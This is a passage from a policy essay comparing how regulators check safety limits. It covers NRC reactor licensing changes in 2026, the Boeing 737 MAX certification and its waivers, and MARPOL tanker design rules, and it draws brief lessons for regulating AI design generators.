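The NRC has to publish its proposals and invite comments, so its changes have come more slowly. On March 25, 2026, it announced Part 53, a new licensing framework for reactors of any type. The older rules prescribe features suited to reactors cooled by ordinary water. Part 53 lets designers show that a different design is safe enough by a standard suited to it. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said that it would let new reactors "safely move faster from concept to construction". Congress ordered the NRC in 2019 to develop new licensing processes, so Part 53 isn't simply a product of the 2025 order.

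In May the NRC proposed a faster track for very small reactors. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) explains that an applicant would have to show that an accident would expose someone at the edge of the site to no more than 1 rem of radiation. The existing rules for large reactors use 25 rem over two hours. The reactor could also hold no more than 10 metric tons of nuclear material. As with ASME's 1943 rule for very cold vessels, applicants would accept a narrower choice of designs, here in return for a quicker review. But they could leave out accidents considered physically unrealistic when calculating the dose, so the strictness of the limit would depend heavily on which accidents the NRC lets them exclude.

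On July 1 came what NRC (2026) called its most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades, a proposal of 553 pages and 17 main measures. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports an estimated saving of up to $1.86 billion for the NRC and the industry. Several measures concern who checks what:

- Plant owners could already make some changes without asking the NRC, provided that the change raised risk only minimally. They could now use numerical risk estimates to show this. They could also change some methods of calculation without NRC review, if they ran an approved programme for verifying them.
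- Owners could request alternatives to more of the requirements in 10 CFR 50.55a, the regulation that imposes the ASME code.
- The NRC would stop overseeing some suppliers of parts and services.
- Designers could depart from the general design criteria, the basic list of what a reactor must be able to do, without requesting an exemption.

The first measure matters most here because the margin changed after 1988 through changes in calculation. But 50.46 has a separate approval procedure for the cladding calculation, so the change may not apply to it.

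Nieh presents the package as a set of options. In POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, he calls the present reliance on exemptions inefficient and unpredictable, and says the NRC shouldn't force new technologies into frameworks that no longer suit them. There is a reasonable case for replacing hundreds of these individual waivers with one published rule. But an exemption requires a reviewer to look at the particular case, and a general permission may not.

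On the same day, the NRC proposed to remove ALARA from its own regulations. Nieh argued that designers of new reactors have no fixed standard for how much shielding counts as reasonable. "It is not lowering the bar on our safety standards," he told reporters. He expects little change at existing plants. Lyman replied that workers and the public could receive higher doses "just to save the nuclear industry money".

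Nieh says developers can't design to ALARA because the meaning of "reasonably achievable" depends on who is reading it. They could say the same of an inspectability rule, since requiring that a competent reviewer understand a design in reasonable time also calls for judgement. A regulator who wanted such a rule to last would need to settle in advance what counts as understanding.

In September the NRC proposed to tie earthquake requirements more closely to risk, make control-room staffing more flexible and change how it imposes new requirements on existing plants, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). In October it issued a final rule that lets applicants for commercial licences reuse earlier authorisations by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense).

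In November the NRC published new deadlines for public hearings, which apply to cases announced from December 3, 2026. National Law Review (2026) reports that the NRC expects most contested cases to finish within about 11 to 13.5 months, and simple ones, including smaller power uprates, in under six. Opponents keep the same right to take part, but they must now name the legal requirement they think an application violates, and NRC staff will no longer compile a hearing file for them.

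The latest change affects the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that Congress created in 1957 to review reactor safety. A November 17 rule would limit it to the reviews that the NRC thinks the law requires, focusing on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals or have the right to recommend new rules and receive a reply within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports it. The estimated saving is small, about $390,000 a year.

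### Which numbers have changed

Most of these changes keep the numerical limits the same but alter the amount of checking around them. The table lists the limits that affect a reactor's design and operation.

| Limit | Change | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section III stress limits | None to the numbers | Alternatives to more of the surrounding regulation proposed |
| Cladding temperature of 2,200°F | None reported | In force |
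| Annual radiation dose | Reports differ | Proposed |
| Dose that triggers a Department of Energy accident investigation | Raised | In the rewritten orders |
| Enrichment of uranium fuel | Above 5% without a special exemption | Proposed |
| Length of a licence renewal | From 20 to 40 years | Proposed |

Nuclear News mentions no change to the 2,200°F cladding limit in its account of the 17 measures, but a summary of a 553-page proposal could leave out such a change. One measure would let applicants meet alternative criteria instead of some existing requirements, and another would set new requirements for fuel that breaks into fragments in an accident. So the old limit could stay in the regulations while some new reactors follow a different one.

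Reports conflict on whether the proposal would change the radiation dose limits, which are currently 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for members of the public. Nuclear News says that the proposal leaves exposure limits unchanged, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists "higher public dose and effluent thresholds" among the changes. Effluent is radioactive material that a plant releases into air or water. Both could be right if the thresholds are levels at which a plant must report or take extra precautions. That would fit POWER's description of defined reporting thresholds, but it is only a guess. POWER also mentions exposure caps that span several years, which might let a worker receive more in one year and less in another.

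The NRC can still resist pressure when the evidence or the comments are strong enough. Executive Order 14300 told it to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which holds that any dose of radiation carries some cancer risk in proportion to its size, and asked it to consider fixed limits instead. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the NRC concluded that the evidence doesn't support a dose below which radiation is safe, and kept the model. Lyman, who opposes the rest of the proposal, agrees with that conclusion. After the comment period, the NRC also withdrew two of its proposals on hearings, including one that would have restricted representation by non-lawyers.

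### A weaker jurisdiction inside one country

A company that wants to test a reactor can now seek approval from the Department of Energy instead of the NRC. The department offers a faster process but no funding. Seth Cohen, a department lawyer, told the industry in June 2025 that his job was to ensure the government was "no longer a barrier".

Four reactors met the July 2026 target, one more than required. Antares Nuclear's reactor sustained a chain reaction on June 4, Valar Atomics' on June 18, Deployable Energy's on June 30 and Aalo's on July 4. The Department of Energy (2026) counts all four towards the target, although Deployable Energy's came through a separate programme. Valar's reactor, on a Utah site that had been empty nine months earlier, is the first that the department has authorised outside its national laboratories, according to POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second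 Reactor to Go Critical* (2026).

The department's route therefore works as a weaker jurisdiction for test reactors. Its orders are looser than before, companies can choose it, and it is no longer confined to government laboratories. The pressure vessel code was harder to avoid because a vessel had to meet the law of the place where it was installed, whereas in Utah the choice of programme decided which agency's safety rules applied.

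The four startups are better evidence of speed than of safety. All were at almost zero power, which leaves little decay heat, so they can't show whether the reactors' cooling would work after an accident. Valar has since begun to raise the power of its reactor, which will start at 100 kilowatts of heat. A large commercial reactor produces about 30,000 times as much. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, which supports the programme, agrees that these aren't commercial reactors, but argues that building prototypes first exposes faults before they become expensive. Finding faults early also helps safety, provided that later reviewers see them.

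Selling power commercially still requires an NRC licence, as Aalo's chief executive acknowledges. The question is how much of the department's work the NRC will accept. Under the October rule, an applicant can cite an earlier authorisation as evidence that a design's safety features work, provided it explains how the authorisation satisfies NRC requirements and addresses any changes to the design, site or assumptions. But the NRC says the rule carries out a section of Executive Order 14300 that calls for the agency to focus solely on new risks, without revisiting those the department has already addressed.

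The NRC says it will still review every application independently, and FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes its statement that "[n]othing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review." After receiving comments about lower standards, the agency added a subsection confirming that safety requirements stay the same. Supporters of the rule, including Valar, called the traditional route slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, pointed out that the Energy and Defense departments may use different risk thresholds and that some of their data could be secret.

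A temperature reading from a test reactor is equally useful to an applicant whichever agency authorised the test. A finding that the shielding is adequate depends on the agency's standard, and the Department of Energy has dropped ALARA from its standard. The department's weaker rules affect only the test site if the NRC takes the readings and makes its own findings, but they also affect commercial plants, without any change to the NRC's text, if it accepts the department's findings. Reuse of the department's work may also extend to fuel factories. American Nuclear Society's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* describes a proposal for a streamlined review of factories that the department has already authorised.

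The NRC's capacity to do its own analysis is also shrinking. In May Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency was losing its "most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. Meanwhile applicants can produce documents faster. Microsoft claims that its generative AI tool cut the work of Aalo's permitting process by 92%. Fewer reviewers with tighter deadlines may face more paperwork, some of it machine-written. An authorisation from another department would give them an easy reason to do little checking of their own, leaving the review independent only on paper.

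None of this shows that it has happened. Guidance for applicants took effect only on November 23, 2026, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The first applications to use the route should give better evidence, especially if they show how often NRC staff question something the Department of Energy had already accepted and whether the design changes as a result.

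## The Boeing 737 MAX: waivers and inherited approvals

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approved in 1967. An aircraft maker can rely on approvals that its older models hold, just as a reactor developer can now cite an authorisation from another department. This spares the regulator from checking the same parts twice, but it also gives the maker a reason to keep each new model as close as possible to the last one, or at least to make it look that way.

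### How an old approval carries over

Before airlines can fly a new model, the FAA must issue a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets its safety standards. A manufacturer that modifies a certified design can apply for an amended certificate instead. The changed-product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, determines which standards the modified design has to meet. The current text, in eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, requires the change and the areas it affects to meet the standards in force on the date of the application. An older standard can apply in three situations:

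- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part in question.
- Meeting the newer standard would be impractical, or would not contribute materially to safety.

A change automatically counts as significant if it undermines the assumptions behind the original certification. If a feature is so novel that existing standards don't cover it, the applicant must also meet special conditions that the FAA writes for it. *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a separate rule in the eCFR, requires the applicant to apply for a new certificate when a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole design.

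The FAA wrote the present rule because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more repeatedly modified ones, according to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000). Applicants at first had to show that the "changed product" met the standards. In 2012 the FAA narrowed this to the change and the areas it affects. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) says the agency had never meant to re-examine the entire product, and that the new wording matched its practice both before and after 2000. If so, the published rule was stricter than the FAA's practice for twelve years.

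The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 1967 design. AviationPros' *Congress Clears FAA to Certify Boeing 737 MAX 7, MAX 10 Unchanged*, a Seattle Times report from December 2022, describes how the FAA repeatedly let new versions keep older cockpit systems because the 737 had proved largely safe in service. This argument is serious because engineers know more about a part used for decades than about a new one, and a manufacturer that had to recertify everything might leave an old aircraft unimproved. But an aircraft's service record doesn't cover parts that are introduced in a later version.

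### How competition produced MCAS

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of the 737's main rival with new engines that would burn about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an all-new replacement for the 737, which would have taken years longer to reach customers. In July 2011 American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 Airbus aircraft. Boeing launched the MAX the following month, with new engines on the old airframe.

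The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher. When the nose pointed steeply upwards, the engine housings created extra lift, which pushed the nose up further. A pilot pulling back on the controls would have felt less resistance as the aircraft approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. FAA standards require the resistance to increase.

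Boeing's solution was a software system called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX would then handle like the 737 pilots already knew.

Boeing marketed the MAX to airlines on its similarity to earlier 737s. It promised that 737 pilots could move to the MAX after a short computer course, known as Level B training, with no simulator time. It agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions. Any new function that pilots had to practise handling would therefore cost Boeing money. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as new could lead to more certification work and training, so they proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing function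 called speed trim.

Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. The original version worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, needed two kinds of sensor reading to agree, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests showed a similar handling problem at low speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the second kind of reading. That left MCAS dependent on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly kept showing a steep angle, MCAS would start again after the pilot had corrected it. Two activations without a correction could move the stabiliser almost to its limit.

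The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how false sensor readings triggered MCAS in service. The day before the first crash, a Lion Air MAX flew to Jakarta with a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until a third pilot, riding in the spare cockpit seat, told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, and the captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

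The design let MCAS push the nose down again and again because of one faulty sensor, and any airliner will sometimes have a faulty sensor. Boeing told airlines about MCAS only after the Lion Air crash, so the pilots on that flight had never heard of it. Some commentators blamed the airlines, though the captains in both crashes had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. Investigators did find that photographs meant to document the Lion Air sensor repair showed a different aircraft, and the FAA revoked the licence of the Florida company that had rebuilt the sensor.

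### What Boeing disclosed, and who did the checking

The FAA delegates part of its certification work to the manufacturers' own employees. Congress has encouraged this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The agency has too few engineers to check every component, and the manufacturer's engineers usually know the design best. But they act for the regulator while the manufacturer pays them. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did this work, 39% of those who answered reported undue pressure.

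After an 18-month investigation, the House committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Boeing had rejected an indicator light for MCAS. In 2016 it also asked the FAA to let it leave the function out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA test pilots knew about the more powerful version of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the staff who set training requirements did not.

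The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and people still disagree about how much of this was deliberate. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee accepted that this might be true but argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the system was broken. The 737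 MAX is therefore close to a case of nominal compliance.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 changed some of the incentives. A manufacturer can't offer a buyer rebates tied to pilot training until the FAA has set the training requirements, so Boeing could not repeat its deal with Southwest. Manufacturers also have to report attempts to pressure the employees who work on the FAA's behalf. Once the FAA has issued the necessary regulations, applicants will have to base their assumptions about pilots' reaction times on test data or similar evidence.

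Delegation survived, although the FAA had taken back the job of certifying that each finished MAX was fit to fly. This certification is a check on manufacturing, separate from approval of the design. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued these certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. Their findings were comparable, so the FAA (2026) returned the job to Boeing in full from July 20, 2026. Few regulators run a side-by-side test like this before they delegate. The test can't show whether both missed the same faults, or whether Boeing will be as careful after it ended.

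### How a conventional design can hide a new one

The changed-product rule and the training requirements both gave Boeing reasons to keep the new aircraft similar to earlier 737s. Boeing kept the airframe, cockpit and handling familiar, and used new software to make the new engines feel like the old ones. Reviewers had less reason to look for new behaviour in the twelfth derivative of the 737 than in an all-new aircraft, which they expect to behave in new ways. An all-new aircraft might also have had software faults, and Boeing could have concealed those too.

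A design-space restriction could create the same incentive. Suppose a rule limited an AI generator to conventional pump housings but left the pump's control software unrestricted. The best-scoring design might be a housing that shakes badly at certain speeds, with software that keeps the motor from running at those speeds. A reviewer looking at the drawings would see an ordinary pump, and nothing in them would prompt the reviewer to ask about the danger if a speed sensor fails. No one would have to conceal anything, because an optimiser finds improvements wherever the rules allow them.

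The FAA already had a clause for novel features, but it only helps if someone recognises a feature as novel, and Boeing had described MCAS as part of an old one. A regulator of design generators could make it harder to present a novel feature this way by applying the restriction to the whole product, including its software. It could also require a list of every function that exists to make a new design behave like an old one, with an explanation of what happens when each function fails. With that list, a reviewer of MCAS would only have had to ask what a false sensor reading would do. These rules would widen the performance gap, since unconventional designs often gain most from their software.

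### The crew-alerting waiver

The 2020 act also required new airliners to have a crew-alerting system that separates warnings, cautions and less urgent advisories, and helps pilots decide what to deal with first. During both crashes, a false stall warning had shaken the control column, adding to a confusion of other alerts. Most modern airliners have such a system, but the 737 doesn't. The act gave the FAA until December 27, 2022 to approve models already under review without one, according to eNCA's *US spending bill gives Boeing reprieve on latest MAX models*. As that date approached, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10 were still awaiting approval.

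Boeing argued that an exemption would preserve commonality, meaning that pilots who know one 737 can move easily to another. This is partly a safety argument, because different alerts in otherwise similar cockpits could confuse a pilot who flies both. Boeing's chief executive also hinted in July 2022 that the company might cancel both models. AviationPros reports that the machinists' union warned Congress of job losses and that the pilots' union at Southwest, which had ordered 234 MAX 7s, asked for the exemption. The Air Line Pilots Association said it was confident in the MAX's safety.

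The pilots' union at American Airlines and two technical experts wanted the alerting system upgraded. The experts proposed a redesign that would probably have cost Boeing at least $1 billion. Families of the crash victims opposed any exemption. Michael Stumo, whose daughter died on the Ethiopian flight, said Congress was acting "without hearings, without data, without scrutiny".

Commonality is a difficult argument for a regulator to reject because every 737 that Boeing delivers with the old alerts is another reason to put them in the next one. Commonality was also the argument for Level B training, which had given Boeing its motive to play down MCAS.

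Congress granted the exemption in a $1.7 trillion spending bill in December 2022, over the objection of Peter DeFazio, who had led the House investigation. The exemption covers any application that a manufacturer filed before December 27, 2020, without naming the two models. Unless Congress changes the law again, a 737 variant that Boeing applies for today would need a modern alerting system, even if keeping the old alerts would preserve commonality.

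Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Boeing's home state of Washington, secured two conditions in return. Boeing must pay for every MAX to get a third, calculated estimate of the angle of attack to check against the two sensors, and a way for pilots to silence a false stall or overspeed warning. Claims Journal (2022) reports that Boeing supported the proposal. This is not very surprising, since the company had already developed both features for the MAX 10, and Canadian and European regulators had said they would require them on existing aircraft. The conditions still made the changes a legal duty in the United States, and inspectors can check compliance by looking at the aircraft.

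But the deadlines depended on Boeing's progress with the MAX 10. New aircraft must have the features from one year after that model's certification, and no MAX may fly without them from three years after it. In December 2022 Boeing said certification would come in late 2023 at the earliest, which would have put the second deadline in late 2026. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on October 20, 2026, so the first deadline is now October 2027, and older MAXs can legally fly without the features until October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash. FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, a 2025 notice, told airlines to expect instructions for installing the hardware only after the MAX 10's approval.

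The waiver protected a large share of Boeing's MAX business. KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports 1,555 undelivered orders for the MAX 10, more than 30% of all outstanding MAX orders, with deliveries expected to begin in 2027. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* describes the plane as the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act. That is accurate only because Congress had amended the act to exempt the MAX 10 from its crew-alerting requirement.

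### The anti-ice exemption that Boeing withdrew

Boeing's second request concerned a physical fault in the heating system that keeps ice off the MAX's engine inlets. In August 2023 the FAA warned in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023) that using the system for more than five minutes in dry air could, in some conditions, overheat the inlet until it failed. The FAA let the MAX 8 and MAX 9 keep flying as long as crews remembered to switch the system off.

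The FAA could not treat the MAX 7 as leniently, because the model still had to meet the standards to get its certificate. Boeing asked the FAA for a temporary exemption until May 31, 2026, while it designed a permanent fix. It said the request followed established FAA processes for ensuring safe operation. Boeing could also argue that one more model added little new risk, since the FAA already allowed hundreds of aircraft to fly with the same fault.

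On January 5, 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The accident was unrelated to the anti-ice system, but it brought Boeing's safety practices back into the news. On January 24, Senator Tammy Duckworth (2024) urged the FAA to refuse Boeing's waiver request. She warned that an overheated engine housing could break apart and send debris into the cabin, or cause the pilots to lose control. Cantwell backed her the next day. Boeing withdrew the request on January 29, saying in a statement that it would "instead incorporate an engineering solution" during certification (CBS News, *Boeing withdraws request for safety waiver for the 737 Max 7*).

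The FAA certified the MAX 7 on August 3, 2026, nine weeks after the exemption would have expired. It required a redesigned anti-ice system and changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts (FAA, 2026), so the anti-ice fault can't account for the whole delay. Still, without the withdrawal, the MAX 7 could have carried passengers with a known fault for more than two years.

Boeing's decision to drop its request for a MAX 7 safety exemption did not fix the fault in aircraft already in service. In The Chronicle's *Under pressure, Boeing drops request for 737 MAX 7 safety exemption*, Dennis Tajer of the American Airlines pilots' union points out that hundreds of MAXs were still flying with it, "dependent on pilot memory to avoid a failure".

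Several differences help explain why one request succeeded and the other didn't. The danger of an engine housing breaking apart is easy to picture, but the benefit of better-ranked alerts is hard to picture or measure. Boeing could fix the inlet without retraining pilots, but a new alerting system would have undercut the commonality with earlier 737s that it was selling. The anti-ice request was also a separate item in a public FAA docket, where opponents could attack it, while members of Congress could reject the crew-alerting exemption only by voting down the entire federal budget. The FAA never ruled on the anti-ice request, so this case doesn't show that the agency would have refused it.

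## Oil tankers: a visible design rule that held across many flags

A shipowner can often escape a rule by registering the ship in another country, whereas Boeing needed an act of Congress. The country of registration, called the flag state, enforces the rules on board, and some countries register foreign-owned ships with few checks. An owner who picks a lax flag can spend less on maintenance, crew and inspections than a competitor under a strict one. Yet in the late 1970s governments agreed on a design rule for oil tankers that cost millions of dollars per ship, and nearly all owners complied.

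Shipping firms put each vessel in its own company, register ships under flags of convenience, and switch to a "last-voyage flag" before scrapping a ship, according to the economist Guillaume Vuillemey. His statistical tests indicate that a dominant motive is escaping legal responsibility, under pressure from global competition. In 1996 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attributed the problem to uneven diligence among the bodies that check ships. These include flag states, insurers and classification societies, which are private organisations that write technical rules for ships and certify that vessels meet them. An owner whose ship fails one society's survey can look for a more lenient society.

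### Two rules against the same pollution

After a tanker delivers its cargo, it needs water in its tanks to stay stable on the way back. Until the 1950s, crews pumped seawater into some of the cargo tanks and washed out the rest, then dumped the oily mixture at sea before they reached port. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1995) estimates in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* that about 0.4% of the cargo stuck to the tanks, or 400 tons per voyage for an average tanker. Tankers discharged a million tons or more a year this way, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

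MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, uses two kinds of rule against this practice. One kind limits what a captain may discharge. Near the coast, discharged water must leave no visible trace of oil, and further out a tanker may release at most 60 litres of oil per mile. Over a return voyage, it may release no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity. For Mitchell's average tanker, the voyage limit is under 7 tons, compared with the usual 400, so a crew that obeyed would cut this pollution by more than 98%.

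The other kind is an equipment standard, which prescribes a physical feature rather than an outcome. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the water never touches oil. Crude-oil washing sprays the cargo tanks with some of the cargo to dissolve the residue, so that the crew can pump it ashore. Large tankers from before 1980 had to have one of these two features, those from 1980 to 1982 had to have segregated tanks, and later ones had to have both.

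| | Discharge limits | Equipment standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the owner | Careful procedures could save $17,000 of oil per voyage | $5 million per tanker for segregated tanks, plus $1,500 per voyage |
| Political support | Oil and shipping companies generally in favour | Most shipping states opposed |
| Evidence of a breach | Oil on the water, or suspiciously clean tanks at the next loading port | Missing equipment, which an inspector in any port can find |
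| Who could punish it | Often only the flag state | Any port the ship visited, which could also detain it |

If a tanker makes 200 voyages in its working life, these figures imply that segregated tanks cost its owner $5.3 million with no return, while careful procedures save $3.4 million of oil. Yet almost every tanker that needed the equipment had it, and captains widely broke the discharge limits, which an economist might have expected to work better. Mitchell's 1994 article *Regime Design Matters* reports "dramatically higher" compliance with the equipment standard.

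Saving oil was less attractive to independent tanker owners than it looks, because they had the work and delay of cleaning up while much of the benefit went to the customer who owned the oil. That helps explain why Mitchell says both rules gave owners strong economic reasons to cheat. Oil companies liked the 1/15,000 limit partly because it forced independent owners to conserve cargo that they would otherwise have dumped.

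### Why owners obeyed the more expensive rule

Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, so Mitchell attributes the difference to how the rules worked. A captain could break the discharge limit alone, at night and far from land. Whoever found the oil then had to link it to a ship. In the 60-litre cases, they also had to leave the prosecution to the flag state, which might have little interest in punishing a ship that paid to fly its flag. Inspectors at loading ports could spot tanks that were too clean, but the countries that exported oil were seldom the ones with polluted beaches.

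Nobody could break the equipment standard alone. An owner who wanted a tanker without segregated tanks had to find a shipyard to build it, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it, and each had its own reputation to protect. The system therefore stopped most violations before the ship was built, instead of trying to catch them at sea. Surveyors and inspectors were already examining ships for other reasons, so governments paid little extra for enforcement. If a noncompliant ship was built anyway, any port could hold it until it "no longer posed a threat to the marine environment", and its owner lost money from the first day.

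The comparison controls for country and date but not for other differences. Mitchell warns in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2006) that a treaty may do well because it is well designed or because its problem was easy. He cites a comparison between a treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, which a limited number of factories make, and one on endangered species, which millions of people could trade. Tankers show a similar contrast, since a few shipyards build the ships but thousands of crews sail them. Governments chose to regulate the shipyards, but the small number of shipyards helped.

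The equipment standard also guaranteed less than the discharge limits would have. Segregated tanks keep oil out of ballast water without any effort from the crew, but crude-oil washing works only when the crew does it. An inspector can see from the equipment that a ship is able to run cleanly, but has to infer whether it does from records and the state of the tanks.

An inspectability rule for design generators resembles the discharge limits more than the equipment standard. It requires an outcome, that a competent reviewer can understand the design, and a firm can falsely claim to have met it, just as a captain can falsify a discharge log. A regulator could turn part of the rule into an equipment standard by listing permitted building blocks, such as the textbook coils and transmission lines of radio chips, and having a program compare each layout with the list. That would make compliance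 easy to check, but it would widen the performance gap, because the list would also exclude unfamiliar designs that a reviewer could have understood.

### Inspection by the country visited

Some flag states are less diligent than others, so the system relies heavily on port state control, in which the country a ship visits inspects it. MARPOL requires ports to treat ships from countries outside the treaty no better than other ships, which removes most of the advantage of registering there. Inspectors check the ship's certificates first, and may go further only if they have clear grounds to believe the ship doesn't match them. The port must keep a ship from sailing while it poses an unreasonable threat to the sea.

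Groups of countries share this work so that a ship doesn't face the same inspection at every stop. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) covers Canada and most of Europe's coastal states. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025. About 60% found at least one fault, and 688, or 4.18%, ended in detention. The detention rate was 3.86% in 2023 and 4.03% in 2024, and all three rates are well above their level before the Covid-19 pandemic. The members also banned 19 ships from their ports in 2025, up from 15 in 2024.

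Detentions are concentrated among certain flags. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors detained Cameroonian-flagged ships in 32% of inspections and Norwegian-flagged ships in 1.3%. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which register large numbers of foreign-owned ships, had rates of 5.9%, 4.4% and 3.2%. All three are on the group's White List of well-performing flags, so registries open to foreign owners are not necessarily lax. Only ships under White List flags can qualify for the lowest risk category, which brings fewer inspections. An owner who moves to a badly rated flag to save money can therefore expect more inspections and a greater chance of delay.

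Other regions report different trends. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* records 35,546 inspections, the most in the group's history, and another fall in the detention rate. In the Black Sea region, the rate rose to 9.07% of inspected ships, the highest since the group there introduced its present inspection system, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. These rates are a poor measure of general compliance because inspectors deliberately pick ships they consider risky. The rates also cover every kind of merchant ship and fault. The most common faults in the Paris group's figures concern fire safety, structure and electrical systems, and seafarers' health and welfare, and none of the five largest categories comes from MARPOL.

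Port inspectors depend on certificates issued by others, often a classification society that acts for the flag state but is paid by the shipowner. Boeing's employees had a similar conflict of interest when they certified aircraft for the FAA. The Paris MoU reports that organisations certifying ships for flag states were responsible for more of the serious faults found in 2025, and calls this a measurable decline in the quality of some of them. An inspector would still notice a missing tank, but might not notice a worn one that the society's surveyor had passed.

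### How the American double hull became an international rule

Tankers had carried oil directly inside a single hull since 1886, according to the National Academies' *Tank Vessel Design, Operation, and Regulation*. A rock that pierced the hull let the oil out. A double hull adds an inner wall, with a gap of up to about two metres between the two, so the outer wall can tear in a grounding or low-speed collision without spilling oil.

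The United States proposed double hulls in the 1970s, and other countries accepted segregated ballast tanks largely to avoid that more expensive requirement. In March 1989 the single-hulled *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required double hulls on new tankers serving American ports and set dates for retiring single-hulled ones. The law also applied to foreign ships, so owners could not avoid it by changing flags.

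Owners could have avoided the rule by sailing elsewhere, but that meant giving up one of the world's largest markets. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) puts American oil imports at 8.1 million barrels a day in 1994, including 7 million of crude. A tanker lasts for decades and may change hands several times, so a single-hulled ship ordered in 1991 would have been hard to resell even if its first owner never planned to visit the United States. Congress did allow exceptions until 2015, letting single-hulled tankers unload at a deepwater terminal off Louisiana or transfer their oil to smaller ships offshore.

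Governments amended MARPOL in March 1992 to require double hulls worldwide. According to a treaty database at the University of Oregon, the rule for new ships covered tankers that could carry at least 5,000 tonnes and were ordered after July 6, 1993 or delivered from July 6, 1996. A separate rule for existing tankers took effect in July 1995. Many owners already needed double hulls in practice because of the American market, so they had reason to want competitors who served other ports to bear the same cost. Mitchell (1993) argues in *Intentional Oil Pollution* that the rules on oil discharges had also grown stronger when the United States replaced Britain as the leading advocate, because it cared more about the problem and had far more power over other countries.

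The international rule accepted some alternatives that offered equal protection, including a tanker with double sides and a horizontal deck halfway up the cargo tanks. Because the deck bears the weight of the oil above it, the oil below presses on the bottom less than the sea outside does. If the bottom tore, water would push in instead of oil running out. The United States refused to accept this design. That left American port inspectors with only one feature to look for, but it also removed any reason for owners to build a ship that might have protected the sea just as well.

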